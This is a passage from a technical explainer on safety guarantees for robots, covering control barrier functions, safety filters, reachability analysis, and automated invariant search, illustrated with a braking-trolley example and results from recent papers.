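Deep inside the safe set, h is large, so the right-hand side is very negative and most commands satisfy the condition. On the boundary, h is zero and it reduces to Nagumo's condition.

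A short calculation shows why h then stays non-negative. The product e^(αt)h changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), and the condition makes the bracket zero or positive. The product therefore never falls below its starting value h(0), which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) ≥ 0

Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, prove a more general version for several barriers at once.

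The same calculation applies if h starts below zero, in which case h has to rise towards zero. Ames and colleagues consider this useful because noise and modelling errors can push a real robot slightly out of its safe set. But the robot needs enough force to return. For example, a trolley 0.4 m from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s has h = −0.1 if b is 1 m/s². With α = 1, the condition requires braking at 1.1 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver.

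Ames and colleagues also report a converse. If a safe set is bounded, h has a non-zero slope everywhere on its boundary, and some controller keeps the system inside, then h satisfies the general definition. The condition therefore does not rule out any such set, and the hard part is finding a set that the robot can stay inside.

### The trolley's safety filter

A safety filter changes a proposed command as little as needed to keep the system in a safe set. With a control barrier function, it solves a small optimisation problem at each control step:

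minimise |u − u_p|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh, with u within the machine's limits

Here u_p is the command proposed by a driver, a planner or a neural network. The filter needs no information about how u_p was produced. If u_p satisfies the condition, it is the best choice, so the filter passes it through unchanged.

At each moment the state is known, so f, g, h and the slopes of h are numbers. The constraint is then linear in u and the objective is a squared distance, so the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes running such a filter on an electric motor drive, where it had 150 microseconds per control step and took 28 in the worst case.

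The trolley has one command and one barrier, so it doesn't need a solver. Substituting its rate of change into the condition gives −v − (v/b)u ≥ −αh, which for a moving trolley rearranges to

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The filter leaves the driver's acceleration unchanged if it is below this limit and otherwise replaces it with the limit. The table shows the limit in m/s² for three choices of α, with b = 1 m/s² and v = 1 m/s.

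| Distance d | Spare distance h | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 m | −0.25 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | −0.75 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | −0.95 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With α = 1, the driver may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² from 2 m away. The trolley must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more at 1 m, and at 0.9 m/s² or more at 0.6 m. The limit never drops below −1 m/s² while h is non-negative, so the brakes can always meet it, which makes h a control barrier function.

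The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. If a driver tries to hold 1 m/s, the filter first intervenes 2.5 m from the wall when α is 0.5, at 1.5 m when α is 1, and at 0.7 m when α is 5. The safe set is the same in all three cases. With a large α, the filter intervenes later and brakes sharply, much like the simple controller that waits until h reaches zero. A small α gives a smoother ride but slows the trolley while it still has plenty of room. If the driver keeps trying to drive into the wall, the trolley slows down and creeps towards it without ever touching it.

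Robots with many joints use the same scheme with more constraints. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a person remotely operating a humanoid that holds a tool near electrical equipment. The model contains three boxes that the tool must not approach. At every control step, the filter finds the closest permitted command for 14 arm joints, subject to 76 constraints.

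Some robots also change state abruptly, for example when a foot hits the ground. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) extends safety filters to such systems by adding conditions for these jumps. The paper's example is a pendulum that bounces off a wall.

### Barriers that demand too much force

A function can separate safe states from unsafe ones and still fail as a control barrier function because the motors or brakes are too weak. Ames and colleagues use the familiar driving rule of keeping a minimum time gap as a barrier for a small wheeled robot that follows another vehicle. Their function is h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, τ is the minimum time gap, and v is the robot's speed.

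For the trolley and its wall, a time gap of 1 s gives h = d − v in metres. On the boundary of the set h ≥ 0, the filter's condition requires braking at v metres per second squared or more. The brakes are just strong enough for this at 1 m/s, but would need to be three times as strong at 3 m/s. A trolley moving at 3 m/s, 3 m from the wall, satisfies h ≥ 0 but needs 4.5 m to stop.

One remedy is to build the barrier from an escape manoeuvre that the machine can perform. Ames and colleagues start with a quantity that must stay non-negative and a manoeuvre such as swerving or braking. They define h at each state as the smallest value the quantity would reach if the machine began the manoeuvre there. For the trolley, the quantity is the distance d and the manoeuvre is full braking, so h = d − v²/(2b), which is the stopping-distance formula.

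Most machines have no such formula, so a computer has to simulate the manoeuvre. The filter also needs the slopes of h, so the computer must work out how the result changes with each state variable. This takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

Backup barrier functions make the idea practical for larger systems. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how they use a backup set and a backup controller. The backup set is a small set of states known to be safe, such as hovering almost motionless, and the backup controller is a fixed control law that keeps the system there. The enlarged safe set contains every state from which the backup controller can safely reach the backup set within a fixed time T. The filter lets the robot do whatever its main controller proposes, as long as the robot stays in this enlarged set.

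Suppose the trolley's backup set contains states in which it has room to stop and is moving at no more than 0.1 m/s, and T is 2 s. Full braking can then bring the trolley into the backup set from speeds up to 2.1 m/s, if there is enough room. But a trolley moving at 3 m/s a hundred metres from the wall is outside the enlarged set, because it can't slow down enough within 2 s. A longer T would include it, but would require a longer simulation in every control step.

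The enlarged set can also be too small because the same controller has to bring the system to the backup set and hold it there. A controller that hovers well may be poor at slowing to a hover from high speed. Van Wijk and colleagues use a separate controller to steer towards the backup set, and the verified backup controller smoothly takes over by the time the system arrives. They prove that the resulting set is still controlled invariant.

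The escape route must be safe at every moment between now and T, which gives infinitely many constraints. In practice, programs check only finitely many moments. Van Wijk and colleagues assume that this is enough if the moments are sufficiently close together. Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, work out conditions under which checking finitely many moments preserves the safety guarantee.

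Another weakness of an ordinary filter is that it considers only the present instant, so it may let a robot drive into a narrow passage and then have to correct its course abruptly. Safari and Hoagg's method plans a stretch of future motion that must end in a backup set, and adjusts the plan and the current command together. If a backup set is known, the optimisation problem always has a solution, even with limited inputs. In 100 trials with a ground robot among dense obstacles, the method had no safety violations, reached the goal more often than the three other methods tested and needed the least computing time.

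Engineers can also search for a valid barrier by computer or derive one from a reachability calculation. Safari and Hoagg say these methods are limited to systems with few variables or restricted dynamics.

### Commands that act indirectly

The filter can act only if the command appears in dh/dt. For the trolley, it does because h contains the speed. If h were simply d, dh/dt would be −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust.

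High-order barriers solve this by repeating the construction. Zinage and Bakolas (2025), in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, describe the general form. For the trolley, it takes one extra step. The condition that should hold for h = d is −v ≥ −α₁d, so define a new function

ψ = α₁d − v

If ψ stays non-negative, so does d. The rate of change of ψ contains the acceleration, so the filter can enforce dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ, which gives

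u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v

With α₁ = 1 per second, ψ ≥ 0 means that d must be at least v. This is the time-gap rule again, with the same faults. At 0.5 m/s the trolley must stay 0.5 m from the wall, although it could stop within 0.125 m. Above 1 m/s, the filter may require more braking than the brakes can provide. Halving α₁ raises this threshold to 2 m/s but doubles the required gap at every speed. The trolley must also start with both d and ψ non-negative, because the proof does not cover a trolley that starts too fast.

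Walking robots need this construction because joint torques affect a foot's position only through its acceleration. Ames and colleagues consider a biped that must place its foot on a stepping stone. This requirement applies only at the end of the step, whereas a barrier must hold throughout. They therefore draw two circles so that a foot staying inside one and outside the other must land on the stone. Each circle gives one barrier. In simulation, the robot walked across stones at varying distances, and neither barrier became negative.

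Quadrotors, drones with four rotors, are harder still because torque affects position only indirectly. Torque changes how fast the drone rotates, which changes its tilt, then its acceleration, and finally its speed and position. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) therefore repeat the construction up to the fourth rate of change, where the torques appear. Thrust already appears in the second, so the final condition would otherwise contain thrust together with its own rates of change. To avoid this, they treat the second rate of change of thrust as the command and add it up over time to recover the thrust. The filter needs four tuning constants for each type of obstacle.

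A common alternative is to define the barrier function on a simplified model. The filter treats the robot as a point whose velocity it can choose, and a separate controller makes the real robot track that velocity. According to *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026), safety of a robot arm's simplified model carries over to the full arm if its actual velocity converges exponentially to the commanded one. The tracking error reduces the set of states that the proof covers.

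Suppose the filter commands a trolley speed of at most αd, and the actual speed can exceed the command by 0.1 m/s. With α = 1 per second, the trolley may move up to 0.1 m past its intended stopping point, so the barrier needs an extra 0.1 m of margin. A larger α reduces this distance, but the commanded speed then changes faster and is harder to follow.

*Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) relaxes the requirement that the tracking error shrink continuously. The error may grow for a while, as long as it falls enough within a fixed time. It must still decay faster than the robot can approach the boundary, and a robot that starts with a large error must start further from danger. Liu and Mallada tested the method only in a numerical example.

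de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures*, asked exactly when safety carries over. For bounded safe sets with smooth boundaries, they proved that it does if and only if the full system, started close enough to the safe motions of the simplified model, stays close and eventually settles onto them. They also found cases in which the shape of the space of possible positions and orientations rules this out. No amount of tuning helps in such cases, and the designer has to choose a different simplified model.

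Liu and colleagues give a practical reason to avoid simplified models for drones. A filter that sets only the acceleration may require a tilt that the lower-level controller cannot achieve. An aggressive manoeuvre may then tilt the drone too far or flip it, even though every command satisfied the barrier condition.

### Barriers that conflict

Two barriers can each be valid and still leave no command that satisfies both. If a wall ahead requires the trolley to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, and a vehicle close behind requires it to brake at no more than 0.2 m/s², the quadratic program has no solution. Zinage and Bakolas point out that a barrier can also conflict in this way with a requirement to make progress towards a goal, or with the limits of the motors.

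The usual remedy is a slack variable, an extra quantity that lets the solver violate a constraint with a penalty. Ames and colleagues put slack only on progress towards the goal, so the robot may stop making progress but must still satisfy the safety condition. Other designs add slack to the safety condition as well. The solver then always returns an answer, but Zinage and Bakolas stress that the answer may be unsafe.

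*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) uses a fallback command when the program has no solution. The fallback respects the drone's acceleration limits but does not guarantee that the drone will avoid the obstacle.

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) measured how often such a fallback fails. In a set of 720 simulated runs, every run without a filter ended in collisions, and none did with the filter. Drones overlapped in five of the 21,088 runs of the paper's controller, each time by less than 1% of a drone's diameter. In all five, the filter had repeatedly found no command that met its constraints and chosen the one that violated them least. Four of these runs had traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, and the fifth had unusually noisy measurements. The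 swarms took 14–23% longer to form up with the filter.

Another approach is to merge the barriers into one, most simply by taking the smallest of the individual functions. Cohen and colleagues note that the result generally has kinks where a different function becomes the smallest, so the command can jump there. Zinage and Bakolas instead construct a single smooth function that covers safety, progress and input limits. If such a function exists, the filter always has a solution. They prove that one exists under certain conditions, but have tested the method only in simulation.

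Some conflicts have numerical causes. Robot arms often represent obstacles as superquadrics, a family of rounded shapes that includes near-boxes and near-cylinders. *SQ-CBF* (Zhao, Brunke and colleagues, 2026) showed that the formula defining such a shape makes a poor barrier. Its value and slopes can exceed 10,000 for box-like shapes, and the solver may then find no solution. Zhao and colleagues instead used the actual distance between shapes, whose steepest slope is 1 almost everywhere. No simple formula gives this distance, so they approximated the shapes with many flat faces and calculated it step by step. With this filter, a real arm worked in cluttered scenes without collisions.

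### Trials on real robots

Liu and colleagues flew a drone three times through a course with nine cylinders standing in for trees and barrels. The reference path ran straight for 5.5 m, and the filter had to steer the drone around the obstacles in its way. A camera system in the room supplied the drone's state, and the program was given the cylinders' positions. The onboard computer solved each problem within the 4 ms available. The drone reached its goal every time without touching anything, and no barrier became negative.

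The smallest value of h was 0.003. The paper defines h as the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius, so the gap was at most about 5 mm, not the 0.055 m that the paper gets by taking the square root of h. The real cylinder was further away, because the team had enlarged each obstacle by a safety margin beforehand.

Three flights without a collision are weak evidence, because the collision rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The team's 300 simulated flights are more informative. None ended in a collision, but in 39 the drone stopped at the edge of an obstacle and never reached its goal. The filter had found a safe command at each step but no route around the obstacle. Liu and colleagues describe this as a known limitation of barrier-based filters and leave it to future work.

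*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with ten people at the joystick. The robot had to reach a target among ten cylinders. A planner predicted what the person would do and combined it with its own command 10 times a second. Two lower layers, running 60 and 500 times a second, turned the result into leg movements. The planner used a step-by-step version of the barrier condition, in which h may lose at most a fixed fraction of its value per step.

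All 50 trials were free of collisions, though by the rule of three this result is still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 6%. People used the joystick for 42% of the trial time, compared with 88% when they drove manually. The planner uses slack variables because a person's command may conflict with a barrier, and its predictions of the person may be wrong. Sambhus and colleagues therefore state that the method gives no unconditional guarantee.

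Moving obstacles leave less time to react. In *Distributionally Robust Acceleration Control Barrier Filter for Efficient UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), people threw objects at a small Crazyflie drone, which kept the required distance of at least 0.2 m in every flight. In one flight, the object approached at 2.26 m/s, the drone reacted after 50 ms, and the separation was 0.205 m. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes its Crazyflie test with five moving obstacles as a demonstration, not a statistical comparison.

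A barrier can become negative on a real robot even though the theorem rules this out for the model. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) reports three runs of up to two minutes in which a drone explored a hall. The drone never touched an obstacle, but in the third run one barrier briefly fell below zero. The barrier included a safety margin of 0.35 m. The drone's centre came within 0.25 m of an obstacle, and its radius was 0.22 m, so the gap was 3 cm.

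## Reachability analysis and the largest safe set

A barrier function is useful only if the robot can stay in the set the function describes. For the trolley, the stopping distance gave the largest such set in one line of algebra, but most machines have no simple formula. Reachability analysis computes these sets from the equations of motion.

### Forward and backward

A forward reachable set contains every state a system can reach from given starting states under given assumptions. Suppose the trolley is 3 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, and the driver may choose any acceleration between −1 and 0.5 m/s². After one second, the trolley is between 1.75 and 2.5 m from the wall. After two seconds, the set includes a state in which the trolley reaches the wall at 2 m/s.

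This does not make the starting state unsafe, because a driver who brakes will stop in time. Backward reachability starts from the failures and finds the states that lead to them whatever the driver does. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) defines the backward-reachable tube as the set of states from which the system will fail even under the best control available. For the trolley, the tube consists of the inevitable collision states and the collisions themselves.

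If the analysis uses an infinite time horizon, the states outside the tube form the largest controlled invariant set. From any of them, some sequence of commands avoids failure forever. Every state along that path also has a safe future, so the path never enters the tube. Any larger set would include states from the tube, where failure is unavoidable.

Reachability analysis with a time limit can give misleading results. A trolley 0.4 m from a wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s can avoid a crash for the next half second, since it travels only 0.375 m in that time under full braking at 1 m/s². But it is then still moving at 0.5 m/s with 2.5 cm left, which is too little to stop in.

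### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the tube by calculating a value for every state. *DeepReach* (2020) describes the calculation as a zero-sum game between the control and the disturbance. The system obeys x′ = f(x, u, w), where u is the command and w is a disturbance, such as wind, that stays within known bounds. The safety margin c(x) might be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and it is negative in a failure. The controller picks u to keep the smallest margin along the path as large as possible, while an imaginary opponent picks w to make it as small as possible. The value function is the outcome when both play perfectly:

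V(x, t) = min over w, max over u, of the smallest c(x) between time t and the final time T

If V is zero or positive, the controller can avoid failure until T whatever the disturbance does. Bojan Derajić's October 2026 dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, assumes that the disturbance can depend on the current command but not on later ones. This is cautious, since real wind does not depend on commands at all.

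The value function satisfies

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, c(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = c(x)

where H = max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∇V · f(x, u, w) | The rate at which V changes because the state is moving |
| H | The best such rate that the controller can secure against the worst disturbance |
| ∂V/∂t | The rate at which V changes because less time remains |
| c(x) − V | The part of the present margin that the robot will lose even with the best control |
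| V(x, T) = c(x) | When no time remains, only the present margin counts |

The second expression in the braces is never negative, because the smallest margin is taken over a period that includes the present. The equation requires the smaller of the two expressions to be zero. If the worst moment is now, V equals c. If it is still to come, V stays constant along the path as long as both sides play perfectly.

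With no time limit, ∂V/∂t disappears. For the trolley moving towards the wall, c is the distance d, there is no disturbance, and the solution is

V = d − v²/(2b)

As before, full braking keeps this quantity constant and weaker braking lets it fall, so H is zero. The other expression, c − V, is the stopping distance v²/(2b), which is never negative, so the equation holds. The condition V ≥ 0 is the invariant d ≥ v²/(2b) from the first section, now derived as the solution to a game.

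If a slope in the track can act as a disturbance, accelerating the trolley forwards by up to 0.2 m/s², brakes rated at 1 m/s² can only be relied on to slow it by 0.8 m/s². The value becomes d − v²/(2(b − 0.2)), and the trolley needs up to 0.625 m to stop from 1 m/s, instead of 0.5 m.

The calculation also supplies the escape manoeuvre, because the command that achieves the maximum in H is the best one to give. The robot can do anything while V is positive, as long as it gives this command when V reaches zero. V can also serve as a barrier function wherever it has well-defined slopes.

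### A trillion grid points

For most machines, a computer has to solve the equation numerically. The standard method divides the state space into a grid and starts with V = c at every point. At each step back in time, it adds H times the step length to V, then replaces any value larger than c with c. It repeats this until the values stop changing.

The trouble is the size of the grid. The table assumes 100 points per variable and 8 bytes per point.

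| Variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the trolley) | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | 100 million | 800 megabytes |
| 5 | 10 billion | 80 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes |
| 12 (a simple drone model) | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion terabytes |

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, concludes that this exponential growth makes direct use of the method intractable in most cases. Derajić puts the practical limit at about five or six variables and notes that even small problems take seconds to minutes. The solution is also valid only for the obstacles included in the calculation, so a robot that discovers a new obstacle would have to repeat the calculation.

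There are several ways round the cost, and each gives up some certainty or generality.

**Decomposition** splits the system into smaller ones. Two groups of three variables need 2 million grid points instead of a trillion. This works only if the equations separate. If both groups depend on the same motor, the two calculations may use different commands for it, and the combined result can label a state safe when failure is unavoidable. A related method treats each obstacle separately, in coordinates relative to the robot, so that one solution serves for every obstacle of the same kind. However, this method can miss states where the robot could avoid either of two obstacles alone but not both.

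**Neural approximation** replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V, as in DeepReach. The network can handle more variables, but its answer is no longer a proof. Near the edge of the safe set, V is close to zero, so even a small error can change its sign.

**Sampled guarantees** quantify such errors. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) seeks assurances for the approximate safe sets that DeepReach produces. The simplest form of sampling draws random states from the learned safe set and simulates the learned escape manoeuvre from each. If the manoeuvre succeeds from all 3,000 sampled states, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails from at most 0.1% of the set. This bound applies to the set as a whole, so a robot that spends its time near the edge may encounter the bad states far more often.

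### Learning the braking distance

Derajić's dissertation is about robots that navigate unknown places with moving obstacles. The robot cannot solve the equation for each new view of its surroundings because that takes too much computation. Instead, a solver calculates V beforehand for many training environments, and a neural network learns to predict it from what the robot observes.

The network does not learn V from scratch. V never exceeds the present margin c, so it can be written as

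V = c − r, with r ≥ 0

The robot calculates c directly from its map, and the network supplies only the correction r, which for the trolley is the braking distance. The network's design prevents r from being negative, so even when the network makes mistakes, it cannot label a state inside a mapped obstacle as safe.

This protection works in only one direction. Suppose the network estimates the trolley's braking distance at 1 m/s as 0.4 m instead of 0.5 m. A trolley moving at that speed 0.45 m from the wall then counts as safe, although it will crash. Derajić therefore treats the learned functions as candidate barrier functions, not as certificates.

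Three of the five methods in the dissertation use two networks to save time. A large network processes the robot's local map and generates the weights of a small one, which estimates V. The large network runs only when the map changes, and the controller can query the small one many times in between.

The first four methods learn from grid solutions, so they can handle only as many variables as a grid can. The fifth, VertexCBF, does not use a grid. It applies to machines whose motion depends linearly on the command and whose command limits have corners, such as full braking and full acceleration. For these machines, some corner always achieves the maximum in H, so the method searches only sequences of extreme commands. It produced barrier candidates for systems with up to 13 variables. No grid solution exists for comparison at that size, so Derajić tested the candidates by simulating a controller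 that used them.

In simulations and in trials with ground robots and drones, the learned functions prevented collisions better than methods based on distance alone. The advantage was greatest when obstacles moved or the planning horizon was short.

Learning cannot compensate for obstacles the robot has not detected. The dissertation assumes that the robot detects every obstacle from far enough away to avoid it. A robot that drives fast towards a blind corner violates this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, detecting a new obstacle can shrink the safe set and leave the robot outside it, because avoiding the new obstacle may conflict with avoiding the old ones.

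### A motion with a verified stop behind it

A robot can also do without the largest safe set if it checks, before each small movement, that it could still stop safely afterwards. It can make this check while working by using forward reachability. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes versions of this method for robot arms that calculate reachable sets for each joint in advance and combine them during operation.

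Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed this approach for arms that work beside people. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, present a version called SARA shield. In each control cycle, which lasts about 6 milliseconds, it does the following:

1. It plans the next short piece of the intended motion and adds a failsafe manoeuvre that brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path.
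2. It calculates the space that each part of the arm could occupy until it stops, allowing for tracking errors.
3. It calculates the space that each part of the person's body could occupy in the same time. This assumes that no body part moves faster than 1.6 m/s, and it allows for errors and delays in measuring the person's position.
4. If the whole motion passes the safety check, the arm carries out the intended piece. Otherwise it carries out the last failsafe manoeuvre that passed.

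If stopping takes 0.2 s, for example, a hand could move up to 0.32 m in any direction, so the check uses the region within 0.32 m of the hand. Exact reachable sets are generally impossible to compute, so the shield uses sets that are slightly too large. The shield may therefore stop the arm unnecessarily, but it cannot miss a possible contact.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. In every later cycle, it either makes a movement that can be followed by a verified stop or carries out a stop that has already been verified. "A verified stop is available" is therefore an inductive invariant.

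Earlier versions required that the two occupied spaces never overlap, so the arm stopped whenever a person might touch it. SARA shield allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough not to injure the person. The limit depends on whether the person could be clamped. A sharp-edged tool may strike a hand with up to 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move, but with only 0.02 joules if the tool could trap it against a table. The shield therefore also uses the reachable sets to rule out clamping, for instance when the gap between arm and table stays wider than the body part.

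Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated how far the arm would have moved along its path while working beside them. The figures are averages over 30 trials and show the arm's progress relative to that of an arm with no safety system.

| Method | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
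| Always move at 0.25 m/s or less | 38.5% |
| Stop when the reachable sets overlap | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary arm, and they might have behaved differently around a moving one. But a test with a real moving arm gave similar figures, 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping when the sets overlap. The shield's calculation took 0.41 milliseconds on average.

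The team also drove the arm into a force sensor, taking five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none exceeded its limit. The guarantee covers only the impact itself, so a separate reaction to contact has to limit any lasting pressure. The proof also assumes that people do not actively push themselves into a harmful contact.

### Checking the computation

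A reachability guarantee also depends on the software that calculates the set. This software uses floating-point arithmetic and has to account for every rounding error. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) presents a way to check the software's results without trusting the software itself.

The method applies to tools that enclose the motion in Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial that approximates the solution over a short time step, together with an interval that bounds the error. The method checks a Taylor model by integrating the velocities that the differential equation gives along every curve inside the enclosure. If all the resulting curves also lie inside the enclosure, so does the true solution.

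In one of the paper's examples, the equation is x′ = x², and x starts at some value z between 1 and 1.25. The candidate enclosure for the first eighth of a second is z + z²t, plus or minus an error of at most 0.125. The recalculated error lies between −0.047 and 0.082, which is within that range, so the enclosure is valid.

Qian and Platzer wrote a checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it accepts only correct results. In their tests on standard problems, it accepted all eight results from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach.

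A rejected enclosure may still be correct, since the flaw may be only in the argument for it. But the rejections led the researchers to real errors. For x′ = x², Flow* reported that x stayed below a limit of about 1.126, although one solution exceeds it by about 5 × 10⁻⁸. JuliaReach produced an upper bound that was too low by about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Errors this small would not affect a robot, but the tools are supposed to give bounds that always hold.

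Checking took between 16 seconds and 31 minutes for the results that passed. A second checker, built into KeYmaera X, needed about eight minutes for ten of the 10,001 steps in one result. The test problems were oscillators and chemical or biological reactions over a limited time, so the method has yet to be tried on a robot.

### Spills and other hazards without equations

The methods described so far require equations of motion, but nobody has good equations for some systems, such as sweets in an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the equations with a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings how camera images change when the robot acts. The model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state for any action.

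A second network, trained on labelled images, estimates the margin ℓ(z) of each latent state z, which is negative after a spill. The value function then satisfies a step-by-step version of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

The latent state has far too many dimensions to compute V on a grid, so a reinforcement-learning program approximates V by trying actions inside the world model. On the robot, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and replaces the action with a safer one if the predicted value is too low.

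Nakamura and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated car problem with a known exact solution. Of 250 starting states from which the car could avoid an obstacle, the filter that used images kept it safe in 240, and a similar filter given the car's true position and heading kept it safe in 246.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the other runs. A competing filter reduced the share to 22%, but only with a setting so strict that the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

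The real-world test used a bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. A deliberately poor controller, which lifted the bag by its closed end, spilled sweets in 73.4% of its 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 26.4%, or four runs, and only a single sweet in three of those. This is a large improvement, but the filter did not make spill avoidance an invariant.

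The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the margin and the value function can all be wrong.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows how badly wrong a world model can be outside its training data. When the robot entered an unfamiliar failure region, the model predicted that the robot would jump straight back to safety. A filter that relies on such a prediction would not intervene. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses a different limitation, that the forbidden outcome is fixed during training, by letting a user specify it with an image at run time.

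Even in familiar surroundings, the latent state may omit the hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a simulated ball in a maze containing a randomly placed block, visible only to the camera. The paper compared three filters. The first used the planner's ordinary latent state, the second used a world model trained partly on safety labels, and the third had its own image encoder trained only on those labels.

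All three used conformal calibration, which gives a statistical guarantee from samples. Each filter gives every action a danger score and blocks actions that score above a threshold. The researchers took 598 hazardous actions held out from training and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. A new hazard drawn in the same way is equally likely to fall at any of the 599 ranks, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%.

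| Filter uses | All hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained partly on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The first filter met the 2% target although its latent state contained almost no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it never distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one. It still met the target because the guarantee averages over all hazards, most of which involved walls.

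Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. When the filter used the separate encoder, the ball reached the same share of goals and collisions fell to 7%. When the filter used the planner's latent state, collisions fell to 4%, but the ball reached only 39% of the goals because the filter stopped it so often.

The 2% guarantee applies to hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. A planner chooses actions differently, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to planned actions for future work.

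## Searching for invariants automatically

A grid calculation finds the largest safe set, but it becomes impractical beyond about six variables. The alternative is to guess a formula for a safe set, possibly smaller than the largest, and then prove the guess correct. In most of the proofs described so far, a person made the guess, but a program can now make it for many systems.

Checking a proposed invariant is easier than finding one. Once the formula is fixed, each proof obligation is a definite statement about all the states in some region, such as "wherever h is zero, h is not falling". A search has to choose among infinitely many formulas and check these statements for each one it tries. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) note in *BarrierBench* that no algorithm can decide safety for every system, even when the velocity is constant within each region of the state space. A search may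 also miss a formula that exists, so failing to find one does not prove that a system is unsafe.

### Learning from counterexamples

Most search programs use a loop known as counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. A proposer suggests a candidate formula.
2. A checker looks for a state that violates one of the proof duties.
3. If the checker finds such a state, the proposer receives it and suggests a candidate that copes with it.
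4. The loop ends when the checker proves that no such state exists, or when time runs out.

Suppose the trolley's brakes deliver 1 m/s² and the controller brakes fully. A search for its safe set might go like this:

| Round | Candidate h | Rate of change of h | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | −v | At d = 0 and v = 1, h is zero and falling |
| 2 | d − v | 1 − v | At d = 2 and v = 2, h is zero and falling |
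| 3 | d − v²/2 | 0 | None |

One counterexample can rule out many candidates at once. Suppose the trolley may start 3 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the proposer tries d − v². The formula equals −1 there, but it must not be negative at any starting state. Any formula of the form d − kv² equals 3 − 4k at the same state, so the counterexample rules out every k above ¾. SMOF's search for monitor rules also pruned many options at a time, but it chose from a finite list.

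### Polynomials and sums of squares

The oldest proposers use a template, usually a polynomial of fixed degree with unknown coefficients. To avoid checking states one by one, they use the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. For example,

x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y²

so the left-hand side is non-negative everywhere. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can search for such a decomposition efficiently.

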